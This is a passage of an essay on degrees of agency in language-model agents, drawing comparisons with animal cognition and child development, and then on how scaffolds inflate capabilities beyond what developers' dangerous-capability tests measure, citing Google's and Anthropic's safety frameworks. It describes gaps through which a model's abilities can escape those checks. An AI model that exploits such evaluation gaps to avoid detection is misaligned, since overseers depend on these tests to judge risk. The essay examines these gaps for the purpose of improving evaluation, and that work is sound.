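If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, there is no objective threshold of goal-directedness for a scaffold to carry a system across. Their argument still allows researchers who agree on a method to test whether "it is trying to win the game" predicts an agent's moves better after its scaffold changes.

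They also point out that a goal can depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that learns to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. The idea fits language-model agents quite well, since the model may be carrying out one small step while a file describes the whole job.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

Animals support the idea that agency comes in degrees, but a single scale is too simple because an individual can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a scale of behavioural complexity that runs from microbes to adult humans, with earthworms, amphibians, dogs and infants in between, and they put language-model agents close to the human end. Yet Clive Wearing could conduct a choir but not imagine his own future, and a scrub-jay may plan better for food than for anything else. Similarly, an agent that writes a program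 to predict moving patrols can be much better than a crow at that kind of prediction but worse at learning from experience.

Research on animals also gives reasons not to trust a single test. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe an experiment in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a reward that moved out of sight inside a container. The container had distracted them, and later tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. People made the opposite mistake with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues.

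A scaffold can cause either mistake. If it deletes the model's reasoning, it may hide what the model can do, as the container hid what the dogs could do. If its checker knows the solution, it may give the answer away, as Hans's owner did. If the score jumps after the scaffold changes, a researcher should therefore check for both problems before concluding that the system has crossed a threshold.

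The comparison with animals helps least in judging how quickly a system can change. Barandiaran and Almendros note that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through playing chess. But the order in which abilities evolved doesn't determine the order in which engineers can build them. Evolution works over many generations, and the organisms at every stage have to survive. It cannot add a finished memory system to a slime mould. We therefore can't infer from evolution's gradual changes how much an ability would improve if somebody added a working part all at once.

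An animal's abilities can change abruptly when one part of it changes. A single operation left the patient HM unable to form new memories of events. His case shows that a large change in ability doesn't always need a long history, although removing a part is not the same as adding one.

Development in children is slow for a different reason. Young children often talk to themselves while they work. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought this was immature speech that children grow out of. Lev Vygotsky, another psychologist, thought it helped them pay attention and solve problems, and that it gradually turned into silent inner speech. Buckner gives the example of a rhyme about rabbit ears that helps a child remember how to tie a shoelace until, after enough practice, the child no longer needs it.

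Buckner suggests that a language model could do for other artificial systems what inner speech does for people. In children, language can reshape other abilities over years of development. Software around a model with fixed weights has a quicker but shallower effect. It can put a verbal reminder in the prompt, but has to include it again whenever the model needs it, because the weights don't change.

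However, the slow learning may already have happened during training. A model trained on notes, plans and tool calls may be able to use a new memory store on the day an engineer installs it. A weaker model may gain little from the same store, just as Qwen3.8-27B gained little from its log on ARC-AGI-3. The effect of new software therefore depends more on whether training has prepared the model to use it than on how long the software takes to write.

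### Testing a model for scaffolds it does not yet have

A system can do serious harm without meeting any philosopher's definition of an agent. If it can break into a computer network, the damage is the same whether the plan came from the model, a search program or a criminal who wrote out every step. The danger depends on what the system can do, so a test of the model has to include the scaffolds that people could give it. How the system's goals and learning are connected matters more for predicting what it will do in situations its instructions don't cover.

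Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model or system may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. It specifies that the company's tests "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding" and extra computing power, so that they also assess systems people will probably build with the model. Google sets an alert threshold for each critical level, intended to give warning if a model might reach it before the next full assessment.

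The framework also says that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them, so the tests should be conservative. AI research is an exception, because Google doesn't expect other groups to put in significantly more effort than it does.

Google fully assesses a new model before first releasing it. Its rules for repeating the assessment on later versions depend on whether a version is meaningfully more capable and whether this undermines the earlier case for accepting the risk. The rules do not list a new scaffold built by someone else for the same model as a reason to repeat the assessment. Google also monitors models after release and may test more often if progress seems to be using up its safety margin. These measures could catch a dangerous scaffold only if Google notices it.

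Testers can miss even simple additions. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. In October 2024, the company reviewed the policy's first year and reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N, in which the scaffold makes several attempts and keeps the best, and prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps.

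Anthropic also reported that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin in its policy, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. The longer interval gives testers more time to build a good scaffold, but it gives everyone else the same extra time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

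A safety margin based on success at long jobs can be misleading because errors compound over many steps. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete a certain 100-step job half the time. In the developer's scaffold, it gets 2% of steps wrong and completes the job 13% of the time, which looks safe. If somebody else's scaffold repairs three-quarters of those mistakes, the same model will succeed 61% of the time. The developer could make it easier to see how close the model is to the threshold by reporting mistakes per step, or the length of job the agent can complete. It could also test the model with a generous scaffold that includes a complete log, tools for running code and many attempts.

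Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations, where testers can see what a system does without first deciding whether it has goals. They admit that the designers of such simulations would have to anticipate how people will use agents. A developer can't include scaffolds that nobody has written yet, so it would need to repeat its tests as new scaffolds come into wide use, even if the model's weights haven't changed.
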